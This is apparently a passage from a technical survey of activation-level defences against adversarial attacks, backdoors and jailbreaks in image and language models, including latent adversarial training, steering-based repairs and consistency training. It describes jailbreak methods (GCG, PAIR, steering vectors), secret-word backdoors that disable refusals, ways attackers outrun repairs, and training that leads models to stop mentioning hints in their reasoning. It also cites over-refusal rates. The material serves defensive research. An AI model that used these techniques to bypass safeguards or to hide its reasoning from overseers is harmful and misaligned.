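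Curved surfaces clearly preserve clean accuracy better than flat ones. With ordinary training, PCA (flat) lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points and the autoencoders (curved) lowered it by 1.9, while robust accuracy was similar.

The last row is the most important. The controls added 17.9 points to the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 when the attacker ignored them, but only 0.05 points when the attacker could optimise through them. On two larger networks, the gains against this informed attacker were 0.65 and 0.30 points. Chen and colleagues also used smaller autoencoders against the informed attacker and trained them on attacked images, so the two tests differ in more than the attacker. They suggest that more expressive autoencoders would do better. They tested the informed attacker only on adversarially trained networks, so these results don't show how much of the rise from 0% to 63.9% would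 survive such an attack on an ordinary network.

The repair also does not strictly preserve the adversarially trained network's behaviour, because raising its clean accuracy from 82.4% to 87.5% requires changing the predicted label on at least 5.1% of clean images. These changes probably come from the training loss, which rewards correct labels as well as accurate reconstruction. One of the embedding functions also works on the input image, so part of the accuracy gain may come from cleaning pixels rather than activations.

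Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on how well the embedding functions describe clean activations. When they replaced their best design for the input with another standard network, SegNet, the clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 92.8% to 83.0% and its robust accuracy from 63.9% to 40.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the controls raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only five or six points, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling so many classes.

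An autoencoder can also move a point that is already clean, which makes the measured distance less reliable. Linear projections avoid this because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, so a point already in the subspace stays there. Chen and colleagues found that penalising large controls helps when the embedding functions are inaccurate, but they have no theory to explain why.

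### An extra prefix for each batch

Yang and Liu apply PCA to a language model without directly editing its activations. They start from prefix-tuning, which freezes the model and trains a prefix, a few vectors that serve as the activations of extra tokens placed before the input in every layer. They use GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, with a prefix of ten positions. The model reads a text and a question about it, then predicts the label as the next token.

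After training the prefix, they record the activations at the position where the model predicts the label, using only training examples that it classifies correctly. For each layer j, PCA on these activations gives a projection Q(j). When a batch of new texts arrives, the method adds a second set of vectors to the prefix and tunes them to minimise the sum over layers of

‖H(j)(I − Q(j))‖

Each row of H(j) is the activation of one text in the batch. The tuning needs no labels and changes only the added prefix vectors. These vectors alter the activations indirectly, through the model's attention to the prefix as it computes the prediction, so the method can reach only activations that some prefix can produce.

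Yang and Liu tested the classification of film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), news by topic (AG's News) and sentence pairs by whether one follows from the other (SNLI). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last attack, a universal trigger, puts the same few words in front of every text.

| Task | Clean | Words changed | Characters changed | Sentences rewritten | Mixed changes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
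| SST-2, original prefix | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| SST-2, extra prefix | 92.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 46.7 | 85.7 |
| AG's News, original prefix | 86.4 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 52.2 |
| AG's News, extra prefix | 86.5 | 53.9 | 24.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 76.5 |
| SNLI, original prefix | 72.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| SNLI, extra prefix | 72.7 | 34.7 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 36.6 | 71.0 |

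The extra prefix worked best against triggers and barely affected clean accuracy. Its benefit against other attacks was much smaller on AG's News and SNLI, and almost zero against character changes on AG's News. Even on SST-2, accuracy under changes within the text was at most 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attacks had pushed accuracy far below chance, so much of the gain there comes from removing the attacker's control over the answer rather than recovering the right one.

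The extra prefix also helped the classifier trained on word changes. After that classifier had trained for 100 passes through the data, the prefix raised its accuracy under the trigger attack from 7.9% to 86.4%.

Correcting the lowest layers worked better than correcting the highest. Yang and Liu corrected only the bottom three, and suggest that this works because errors accumulate from the bottom up. Correcting three layers worked significantly better against triggers than correcting more layers.

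The results under the trigger also depend on how many texts are processed together. For a batch of two or more, the method subtracts the batch's average activation before measuring the distance. It can't do this for a single text, because subtracting the text's own activation would leave zero. On SST-2, accuracy under the trigger was 73.1% with one text at a time, 84.7% with two and 86.7% with four. The other attacks showed no such gap.

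Tuning the prefix takes far less time than adversarial training, but it has to be repeated for every batch. Yang and Liu also don't make clear in their main results whether the attacker optimised the text with the extra prefix in place. Chen and colleagues showed how much this can matter. Independent re-evaluations are especially valuable for defences that adapt at test time.

### Letting the network settle

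A designer can build layers that shrink small disturbances without having to search for a correction. Many networks compute x + F(x) at each layer, which resembles one step along a solution of the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). An equilibrium is a point x* where F(x*) = 0, so a state placed there stays there. The equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable if states that start near it remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. For example, under dx/dt = −(x − x*), the distance from x* is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ after time t, so about 5% of a perturbation remains after three units of time.

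SODEF, which Kang, Song and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea to classification. Chen and colleagues describe it as enforcing Lyapunov stability during training, so that a perturbed state moves back towards the equilibrium for the clean input. It builds a robust network from the start instead of repairing an existing one.

Stability helps only if the perturbed state remains in the region that leads to the right equilibrium. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, which could represent two classes. If an attack moves a clean state from 1 to 0.2, the state returns to 1. If the attack moves it to −0.2, the state goes to −1, and the network becomes more confident in the wrong class than it was just after the attack.

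### A Hopfield-type module for leaked models

In *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (accepted by the *ETRI Journal* in February 2026), Shin, Yun and Bae add stable dynamics to a trained classifier. They address the threat of an attacker who obtains a copy of a model's weights, uses the copy to craft adversarial images, and sends them to the version in use. The owner wants to change that version quickly so that the images no longer fool it.

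The module follows the first activation function of the backbone. It contains two differential equations in sequence, each of the form

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − εx + F(x₀)

where x₀ is the activation that enters the module, σ is ReLU, W is a trained convolution, F is a small trained layer and ε is 0.12. Hopfield networks are systems that settle into states of low energy, and this equation behaves in the same way. It moves x downhill on the energy

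½‖σ(Wx)‖² + (ε/2)‖x‖² − F(x₀) · x

For a fixed F(x₀), the energy has a single lowest point, and any two states approach each other at a rate of at least ε. After one unit of time, the distance between them is at most 89% of what it was.

This guarantee is weak against attacks because an attacked input also changes F(x₀), which moves the lowest point. Training still has to find values of W and F that cancel the perturbation. The module learns these values from attacked images, unlike the methods based on PCA or autoencoders. The stable form mainly keeps training under control. Shin and colleagues found that the gradients exploded without an additional rule that fixes the scale of W.

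They froze the backbone's weights but let its batch normalisation statistics (the running averages used to rescale activations) change with the module. Clean behaviour can therefore change in later layers too. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on attacked images. The table gives results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The standard attacks are FGSM, PGD-20 and Carlini–Wagner, and the transfer attacks are four methods designed to work across models.

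| Repair | Clean | Standard attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, best result | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Module after 1 epoch | 89.9% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| Module after 50 epochs | 90.4% | 84.8% | 80.0% |

The 90.4% and 84.8% are results after 50 epochs, although the abstract links them to training on 5% of the data. With 5% of the data, Shin and colleagues report robust accuracy of 73–75% on two other networks, WideResNet and InceptionV3. This almost equals the best fine-tuning result on WideResNet, but on InceptionV3 it is 7.5 points lower under the standard attacks. An epoch takes nearly as long with the module as with adversarial training, so the module saves time by needing fewer batches.

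The attacker made these attacks with the leaked model, which did not yet contain the module, so the 84.8% is not comparable with the 47.3% that A3 reached under AutoAttack, where the attacker had full access to the module. The comparison with fine-tuning uses the same test images but still favours the module, because the module trained on attacks made with the same leaked model, while the fine-tuned network trained on attacks against itself. Even so, on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet backbone, the module was less accurate than fine-tuning under transfer attacks (46.1% compared with 55.6%), although its clean accuracy was 12 points higher.

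Shin and colleagues also simulated a leak every three epochs. From the second leak on, the attacker has a copy of the module as well. The owner responds by resetting the module to new starting values and retraining it, so the attacker's copy is always out of date. Accuracy recovered quickly after each leak. The defence depends on retraining faster than the attacker can obtain the new version, and the paper reports no test in which the attacker has the version currently in use. In a harder simulation, the attacker kept up to 30 leaked versions and combined them. The module remained robust when trained on attacks that used the average gradient of all the leaked versions.

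The module's position mattered, as it did for the prefixes. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, placing the module after the second activation function gave 57.4% clean accuracy and 45.6% accuracy under the standard attacks, while placing it after the fourth gave 21.2% and 23.0%. This may be because perturbations have had less chance to grow in early layers, but Shin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

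### Attacked activations that look clean

Backdoors are a difficult case for any method that measures distance from clean activations. An attacker who controls the training of an image encoder can make it map every image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to the cluster of vectors for a chosen class. If that class is ostrich, an image of a dog with the trigger gets the vector of an ordinary ostrich image. Projection would leave this vector unchanged because it already lies among clean vectors.

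In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) get the missing information from other encoders. Their method relies on the tendency of separately trained large image models to agree on which images are similar. This agreement comes from training rather than design, since versions of the same models with random weights show almost none. If several trusted encoders place an image among dogs but the suspect encoder places it among ostriches, the disagreement is evidence of tampering.

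The detector takes the suspect encoder's vector and the trusted vectors for an image and computes an energy that is low when the vectors agree. It trains only on clean images. Matching examples combine the suspect and trusted vectors for one image, while mismatched examples combine the suspect vector for one image with the trusted vectors for another. The paper proves that for an ideal detector, the average energy of mismatched examples exceeds that of matching ones by at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted vectors, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

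The theorem describes vectors paired at random, which are easier to detect than the vectors some backdoors produce. If the trigger makes the model represent a dog as a wolf, the false vector may still agree fairly well with the trusted ones. The proof also assumes that the trusted vectors are clean, but attackers can use public encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, and might craft an image that makes several of them produce false vectors at once.

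The method trains a denoiser D to repair vectors. It adds random noise of size s to a clean vector z from the suspect encoder, and D learns to recover z from the noisy vector and the trusted vectors. D multiplies the noisy vector by s₀²/(s² + s₀²), where s₀ is the spread of clean vectors, and adds a learned term. When s is a third of s₀, the factor is 0.9, so the output starts close to the vector the attacker chose. The factor falls to 0.1 when s is three times s₀, so the output comes almost entirely from the learned term, which can use the trusted vectors.

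Restoration depends on the trusted vectors. Without them, a purifier could block the attack by moving a triggered dog image's vector out of the ostrich cluster, but that vector wouldn't contain the information needed to move it towards dogs rather than cats. The trusted encoders supply that information, and the denoiser translates it into the suspect encoder's own space, so systems built on that encoder can still use it. Any detail that the trusted encoders don't capture is lost once the trigger has overwritten it.

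## Generating the perturbations to train against

As with Yang and Liu's text classifier, a repair trained on one kind of attack may do little against others. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with AlphaSteer, an existing defence that corrects a language model's activations so that it refuses harmful requests. They trained it for Mistral-7B on examples of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. GCG's success rate fell from 63% to 9%, but five other kinds of jailbreak still succeeded 32% of the time on average. One of the five was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. PAIR's success rate fell to 8% only when the training set covered all six kinds of attack.

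Designers can avoid relying on known attacks by perturbing the activations directly during training. They must then choose how to generate the perturbations, how large to make them and where in the network to add them.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, then trains the network to give the right output despite it. Casper and colleagues write the objective as

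min over θ of Σ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + d), y)

where the sum runs over the training inputs x, y is the correct output, and θ contains the weights of both the lower part f and the upper part g. The inner maximum represents an attacker who wants a high loss, and the outer minimum represents training. Each training step has five parts:

1. Run a batch of inputs up to the chosen layer to get h = f(x).
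2. Start from a small d, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to d, and move d a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If d is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε. Repeat parts 2 and 3 several times. This search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.
4. Hold d fixed and update the trainable weights to lower the loss at h + d.
5. Add a loss on clean inputs, or alternate with batches of clean data.

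In the worked example from the training objective, the score was h₁ + 2h₂, a positive score meant class A, and input P had the activation (2, 0). The score falls fastest in the direction (−1, −2), so a first step of length 0.6 gives d = (−0.27, −0.54). A second step increases the length of d to 1.2. If ε is 1, this is too long, so the search shortens d to (−0.45, −0.89), which lowers the score from 2 to −0.24 and changes the answer to B. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the score at this perturbed activation.

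The same procedure can train a correction module C on a frozen backbone. The search should then maximise D(g(C(f(x) + d)), N(x)) to find perturbations that the current module fails to undo. If it ignored C, it would keep producing perturbations that fool the original network, including many that the module already handles. Only the weights of C change in part 4, and the perturbation must enter before C. Casper and colleagues instead use the method to fine-tune the model itself, and their target is the correct output rather than the reference output.

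The experiments tested the method on three kinds of model, each with backdoors trained into it beforehand. For comparison, they used ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones. The random perturbations show whether searching for adversarial ones is worth the extra computation.

In one ImageNet experiment, researchers used latent adversarial training on a ResNet-50 for one epoch, perturbing the activation that follows its convolutional layers. They then tested the classifier against 18 attacks not used in training. They repeated the training with several values of ε and compared clean and robust accuracy at several points in each run. All the best trade-offs came from latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed pixels, usually left the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

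The gains on text were much smaller. For DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to detect descriptions of injuries, Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 3 of 24. They summarised each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs. Latent adversarial training improved this area by only about 1% more than perturbing the token embeddings did. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they perturbed layer 4 of 32. Latent adversarial training removed backdoors better than the embedding method with training text from one collection of conversations, but worse with text from another. In some runs, all three methods strengthened the backdoors, although none of the training text contained a trigger.

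### Aiming the search at a particular failure

The search above is untargeted, since any rise in the loss counts as success. A language model that produces gibberish instead of a refusal has a high loss, but it has not done anything harmful. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the search a specific bad output ỹ to produce:

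min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + d), ỹ)

Training then minimises the loss on the good output y under the same d. For harmful requests, ỹ is a harmful reply r and y is a refusal c. The search uses both replies, minimising

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

so it makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. The training loss is the same formula with r and c exchanged.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate L2 limit at each layer, chosen by trying several values. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the defender use different replies to the same prompt. To preserve clean behaviour in Llama-3-8B, they added to the training loss the KL divergence between the original and trained models on ordinary conversations, with the original model as the first argument.

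The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same pairs of replies but no perturbations. The last column gives the results for perturbing both the token embeddings and the four layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
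| AutoPrompt, a search over tokens | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in every row except PAIR, where it made the model worse. The perturbations then cut the remaining successes by at least half. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from the deeper layers, because the model also trained on perturbed embeddings. The rates depend heavily on the grader. A second automatic grader put PAIR's success against the original model at 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although it ranked the defences in much the same way.

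Training with the search took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone. Searching for attacks in text takes far more passes. R2D2, which trains against GCG strings, took 6,558 times as many as refusal training on Llama-2-7B.

An untargeted search gave similar protection against some of these attacks. It protected much less against GCG and against attackers who write the start of the reply, but it reduced general performance less.

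The targeted version lowered Llama-3's score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3%. The trained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. But Chen and colleagues tested refusals with OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. The original Llama-3 refused 7.4% of them, and a version with latent adversarial training refused 38.4%. The GPT-4 requests were probably too easy to reveal this tendency to refuse harmless questions.

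Sheshadri and colleagues also used the targeted search to remove backdoors, which provides better evidence that training on activations can cover unknown inputs. They took five models in which a secret word switched off refusals, and trained them without using the word. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. A separate model scored the replies for harmlessness. For one backdoor, the score with the secret word in the prompt was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with latent adversarial training. Without the word, the two trained models scored 4.13 and 3.92 respectively, so the perturbations reduced harmlessness only slightly. Their MMLU scores usually differed by a percentage point or less, though in one case the perturbations lowered the score by 2.3 points.

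The objectives for jailbreaks and backdoors optimize over all the model's weights. In some experiments on removing knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained a rank-64 LoRA update, so the method also works with the original weights frozen.

Training on perturbed activations does not guarantee protection against an attacker who writes to activations directly. Both papers test their models with inputs, and Mishra and colleagues overcame the refusals of a Llama-3-8B trained this way by writing to its activations. Their steering may have exceeded the size limit used in training. It may also have changed activations at the reply's tokens, which Sheshadri and colleagues' search does not change.

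### Random noise at a weak layer

Gu and colleagues use random noise instead of searching for perturbations. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, starts from the cases in ASABench. It adds the same kind of rescaled random noise at the layer where noise broke the model's refusal, and trains the model to still give its original safe reply. Training lasts 20 steps on four GPUs and covers at most about 160 examples. The method changes the model's own weights rather than adding a separate patch, then mixes the new weights with the original ones to limit the damage to other abilities.

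The table shows results for three instruction-tuned models before and after training. The second column averages the failure rates at the weakest layer and at the nearest layers before and after it. The third column uses ordinary harmful requests from another benchmark, HEx-PHI, with no noise.

| Model | Failures under noise | Harmful requests answered, no noise | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
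| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% → 22% | 20% → 16% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% → 9% | 63% → 16% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 28% | 37% → 33% | 82% → 79% |

The Qwen model improved on both safety measures but lost four points in maths. Llama-3.1-8B changed little, possibly because the mixing kept only a tenth of the trained change. Gu and colleagues measured maths and commonsense reasoning, but not refusals of harmless requests. This omission is serious because every training example pairs a harmful request with a safe reply, and the loss includes no ordinary conversations to discourage the model from refusing everything.

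The test noise is also the same kind as the training noise, so these results are little evidence of robustness to a gradient attack. In a space of n dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. For n = 4,096 that is 1/64. If a model's refusal depended on a single direction, noise as long as the activation would typically do no more harm than a perturbation 1.6% as long that points along that direction. Real models are more sensitive to noise than this, as Shi's random vectors showed, but training on random noise still mostly misses the worst directions.

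### Removing the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces the search with a fixed rule. It defines the refusal direction r̂ as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1. During training, it removes the component along r̂ from each harmful request's activations h by adding d = −(h · r̂) r̂, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The method relies on the finding that many kinds of jailbreak work by weakening this direction, so removing it approximates the worst perturbation with little compute.

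The approximation improves as r̂ gets closer to the direction to which refusal is most sensitive. Suppose the refusal score is linear in h, with gradient w. Removing r̂ changes the score by (h · r̂)(w · r̂), while the worst perturbation of the same length changes it by |h · r̂| ‖w‖. The ratio of the two is the cosine between w and r̂. If the cosine is 0.9, removing r̂ does 90% of the possible damage and requires only one dot product. If it is 0.3, a search could find perturbations of the same length that do more than three times as much damage.

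The rule also sets the size of the perturbation, so the designer has no ε to choose. The length of d relative to the activation is |cos(h, r̂)|, which varies between requests. This can be too small to represent an attacker with write access, who can add a steering vector that pushes the component along r̂ well below zero, whereas the rule only reduces it to zero.

### Simulating jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* generates many different directions without using jailbreak examples. It builds on an existing technique for discovering steering vectors without labels. The technique looks for unit vectors v that can be added at an early layer to cause large changes at a later layer, consistent across prompts. A penalty keeps the vectors different from one another. In Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues add the vectors at layer 12 and measure their effects at layer 20.

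Some of these vectors change the language or tone of the reply, while others make the model answer harmful requests. Out of 512 vectors, an average of 148 made Llama-3-8B answer a given harmful request, compared with 185 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 267 for Mistral-7B. Adding such a vector v to the activation h of a refused request gives a simulated jailbreak, h + Rv, where R sets the size of the change.

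The repair is a small network F that takes an activation and returns a single number. Training makes F high for activations that lead to refusal and lower for others. When the model is in use, the repair moves an activation uphill in 20 steps,

h ← h + η∇F(h)

at one token near the end of the prompt. The language model's own weights stay frozen. For activations of width 4,096, F has about 10.5 million weights.

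Training alternates between adjusting the vectors v and updating F. The first step finds simulated jailbreaks where the slope of F is small, since the repair would hardly move those activations. The second step makes the slope steeper there. On benign activations, training penalises any slope, with a weight 100 times as large, so that the repair leaves them almost unchanged. This preservation loss applies to the correction itself and doesn't require running the rest of the model.

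Chen and colleagues compared the result with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. In the table, "attacks" is the average success rate over six kinds of jailbreak, and "refused" is the share of harmless OR-Bench questions that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Refused | Mistral-7B: attacks | Refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 7.4% | 59.7% | 1.7% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
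| Circuit breakers | 3.9% | 49.0% | 5.4% | 83.3% | 5.7% | 35.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1% | 38.4% | 6.7% | 32.3% | 5.8% | 28.3% |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 23.3% |

The three defences block attacks about equally well and differ mainly in how many harmless questions they refuse. Simulated jailbreaks did best on all three models, but the comparison favours them because 500 of the training examples came from OR-Bench itself. Even with that advantage, the repaired Mistral model refused about one borderline question in five, up from one in sixty.

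The attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 12.6% when the attacker ran GCG on the repaired Mistral model, and to 15.5% when the attacker also looked for activations where F has little slope. Both rates are far below the original model's 63%.

An attacker who writes to the activations would probably succeed more easily. Training penalises slopes steeper than 1, and for Llama-3-8B the step size η is 0.05. If the slopes stay near that limit, the 20 steps move the activation by a total distance of about 1. The mean activation in Shi's Llama model had a length of about 14, so even a modest steering vector could outweigh the correction. The attacker could also write at a later layer or another token, which the repair doesn't change.

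### Perturbations of the wrong size

If the training perturbations are too small, the network already handles them and learns almost nothing from training. In the worked example, a perturbation must be at least 0.89 long to change the answer for P, so training with ε = 0.5 would use only activations that the network already classifies correctly. When this happens, the loss under perturbation starts close to the clean loss, and the repaired network is no more robust than the original.

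The designer can check for this before training by running the search on the original model with perturbations of different sizes, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length. Any size at which the attack almost never succeeds is too small to be useful on its own. The designer should also test random perturbations of the same lengths, as Casper and colleagues did. If these do as much damage as the ones the search finds, the search is probably failing, for instance because it takes too few steps.

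Perturbations that are too large can make the task impossible. If two clean inputs have different reference outputs and their activations are a distance s apart, an attacker with ε of at least s/2 can move both activations to the midpoint, where no module can tell them apart. In the example, P is at (2, 0) and belongs to class A, while an input at (1, −1) belongs to class B. They are 1.41 apart, so perturbations of length 0.71 can move both to (1.5, −0.5). At a relative size of 1, an attacker can choose d = −h, which sets the activation to zero and erases all the information it held.

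This conflict may make a language model refuse harmless requests. A large enough perturbation can give a harmful request the activation of a harmless one, and training then teaches the model to refuse at that activation. This would explain the refusals on OR-Bench, although none of these studies varied ε to test this. Other symptoms are a training loss that levels off at a high value and a drop in clean accuracy. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, the removal failed completely if they perturbed an earlier layer with too large a limit.

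Large perturbations may also train the network on activations that it will never meet. Several checks can keep them realistic:

- Casper and colleagues clip h + d so that no entry falls outside the range of values in the unperturbed batch.
- They also tried a limit that scales with the spread of each entry, so that entries which normally vary a lot may change more. It made no clear difference.
- Sheshadri and colleagues used PCA to scale the limit along the main directions of variation. The model forgot less of what they wanted it to forget, but kept more of its general ability. They switched to LoRA in the same experiment, so the scaling may not be the cause.

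These limits suit attacks through crafted inputs, which can only produce certain activations. An attacker who writes directly to the activations can ignore the limits, so a repair against direct writes should use training perturbations of the sizes in its threat model, even when those sizes look unnatural.

Chen and colleagues set the perturbation's size R by measuring how the model responds. When R is small, doubling it roughly doubles the effect at the later layer, so the Jacobian J predicts the effect as RJv. They found that perturbations in this range are too weak to produce jailbreaks, while much larger ones produce nonsense. They therefore choose R so that the difference between the actual and predicted effects is a vector 50–75% as long as the predicted effect. Unlike a fixed ε, this rule can transfer between models whose activations differ in length.

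After training, the designer should repeat the sweep on the repaired network at perturbation sizes above and below the one used in training, because a module trained on a single size may overcorrect smaller perturbations. Gu and colleagues' method runs this risk because its noise is always about as long as the activation. Liao and colleagues avoided it in their denoiser by training on attacks of many sizes.

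### Too few layers or directions

A repair trained at one layer can leave other layers vulnerable. The layers in between transform a perturbation added at layer 8 before it reaches layer 20, so training at layer 8 may never expose layer 20 to the vectors an attacker could add there. Gu and colleagues' training changed which layer was weakest in all six models they tested, for example from layer 27 to layer 14 in the Qwen-2.5-7B base model. In every model, the failure rate at the new weakest layer was lower than the old maximum, so the training helped at more than one layer.

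The best layer to perturb also depends on the task. Casper and colleagues trained their injury classifier with perturbations at different layers, scaling them to the size of the activations for a fair comparison. Most early layers worked well, and layer 3 worked best. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers.

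To test for this failure, the designer attacks the repaired network at layers that training did not use. If the network was trained at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, sensible choices would be layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. If the attack succeeds much more often at layer 12 than at layers 8 and 16, the network has learned something specific to the trained layers.

Perturbations that all point the same way cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues compared their varied directions with a search for perturbations that made every reply begin with the same words, something like "sure, here is the step". Training against the fixed opening gave less protection, and its benefits levelled off early. Sheshadri and colleagues search less narrowly, targeting a different harmful reply for each request.

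To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues measured how well the simulated activations covered those of real jailbreaks. For each kind of jailbreak, they used PCA to find the ten main directions of its activations. They then computed the share of each simulated activation's squared length that lay in those directions, and averaged the 20 highest shares. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has 9/25, or 36%, of its squared length along the first axis. With varied directions, coverage rose for all six kinds of jailbreak during training, and attack success fell. With the fixed opening, coverage rose mainly for a few kinds. Because the measure uses only the 20 highest shares, a high average means that some simulated activations resemble those of real jailbreaks, but not necessarily that most do. Chen and colleagues present the measure as an aid to interpretation, not proof of the cause. They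 also expect their method to miss requests written in ciphers or encodings such as base64, which may produce activations that adding a vector cannot reproduce.

A simpler check, which needs no real attacks, is to compute the average cosine between pairs of training perturbations. This is near 1 if they all point the same way and near 0 if they are spread out. For the 512 vectors in Llama-3-8B, it was 0.11. Refusal feature adversarial training would fail this check because, by design, all its perturbations lie along r̂. Such a repair needs one test with perturbations at right angles to r̂ and another with r̂ recomputed from the trained model, because training may have moved the direction refusal depends on.

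## Consistency training in language models

Consistency training pairs a clean prompt with a version that contains an attack or a misleading hint, called the wrapped prompt, and trains a language model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one. A designer who already has attacked prompts can use this method to train on the perturbations those prompts produce, whereas generated perturbations are useful when nobody knows what the attacks will look like.

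In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches hidden states, and compared it with the older bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which matches replies.

### How the two methods train

Shah and colleagues carry out ACT in five steps:

1. Pair a clean prompt with an adversarial rewrite. For example, the clean prompt asks how to make explosives, and the rewrite asks for the same information in the voice of a chemistry professor preparing a safety lesson.
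2. Run the original model on the clean prompt and store its hidden states.
3. Compare the two prompts from the end backwards to find the longest run of tokens they share.
4. Run the model in training on the rewrite, and add up the squared distances between its hidden states and the stored ones, over the shared tokens and all layers.
5. Add the same loss for a harmless prompt paired with itself, multiplied by a weight λ, and update the trainable weights.

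In the example, the two prompts share only the closing markers. In a model with 36 layers, six shared tokens give 216 pairs of vectors to compare, however long the prompt or reply is. This small number of tokens can be enough because the hidden states just before the reply already depend on the whole request.

The pairs in step 5 supply the preservation loss, and Shah and colleagues set its weight λ to 1 in all but one case.

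BCT uses the same pairs but trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the clean reply to the original prompt, so the two prompts don't need to share any tokens. Shah and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and their BCT targets could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

Training a model to copy a whole reply also constrains parts of the reply that the designer may want to leave free. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, BCT made two models less likely to mention a misleading hint in the prompt, even on questions where the hint still changed their answer. The model is trained to copy its reply to the clean prompt, which never mentions the hint, so training penalises any mention. Someone who reads the model's reasoning to spot manipulation would miss some cases. The paper did not test ACT for this problem.

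Either method can change the original weights or train an addition to them. Irpan and colleagues changed the model's attention weights, while Shah and colleagues trained LoRA updates. Anyone who merges a LoRA update into the weights should retest the merged model. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that merging into 16-bit weights changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a preset tolerance.

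### Why ACT does not match every token

Copying clean activations over every prompt token worked well in Irpan and colleagues' patching test, but training the model to match them at every token led to divergent behaviour. They don't explain why. A likely cause is that the two prompts don't line up. Padding the shorter prompt on the left aligns the ends but leaves extra words in the longer prompt opposite padding, and words in a rewritten request opposite unrelated words. Training would then have to turn the activation for a word such as "expert" into the activation for whatever sat opposite it, which would differ from pair to pair. Patching avoids this because it inserts the clean activations without requiring the model to compute them.

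Matching only the shared ending gives each token a sensible target, but it leaves few tokens to match when the attack comes at the end of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a suggested answer placed before a multiple-choice question, so the shared ending covered the whole question. When they then moved the suggestion to the very end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the cases in which a wrong suggestion changed the answer.

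Later suggestions might have a stronger effect on the model, so Gupta and colleagues also compared suggestions in different positions that the original Llama model followed at similar rates. ACT removed 82% of the wrong answers caused by suggestions before the answer options, but only 17% of those caused by suggestions after them. The shared-ending rule is probably not the only reason for this gap, because BCT doesn't use the rule and its effect also weakened for later suggestions. BCT made Llama more likely to follow wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt than it was before training. Both methods used only training prompts with the suggestion at the front.

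### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. They built jailbreaks by adding role-play, prefixes and suffixes to harmful requests, or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

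The table averages two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

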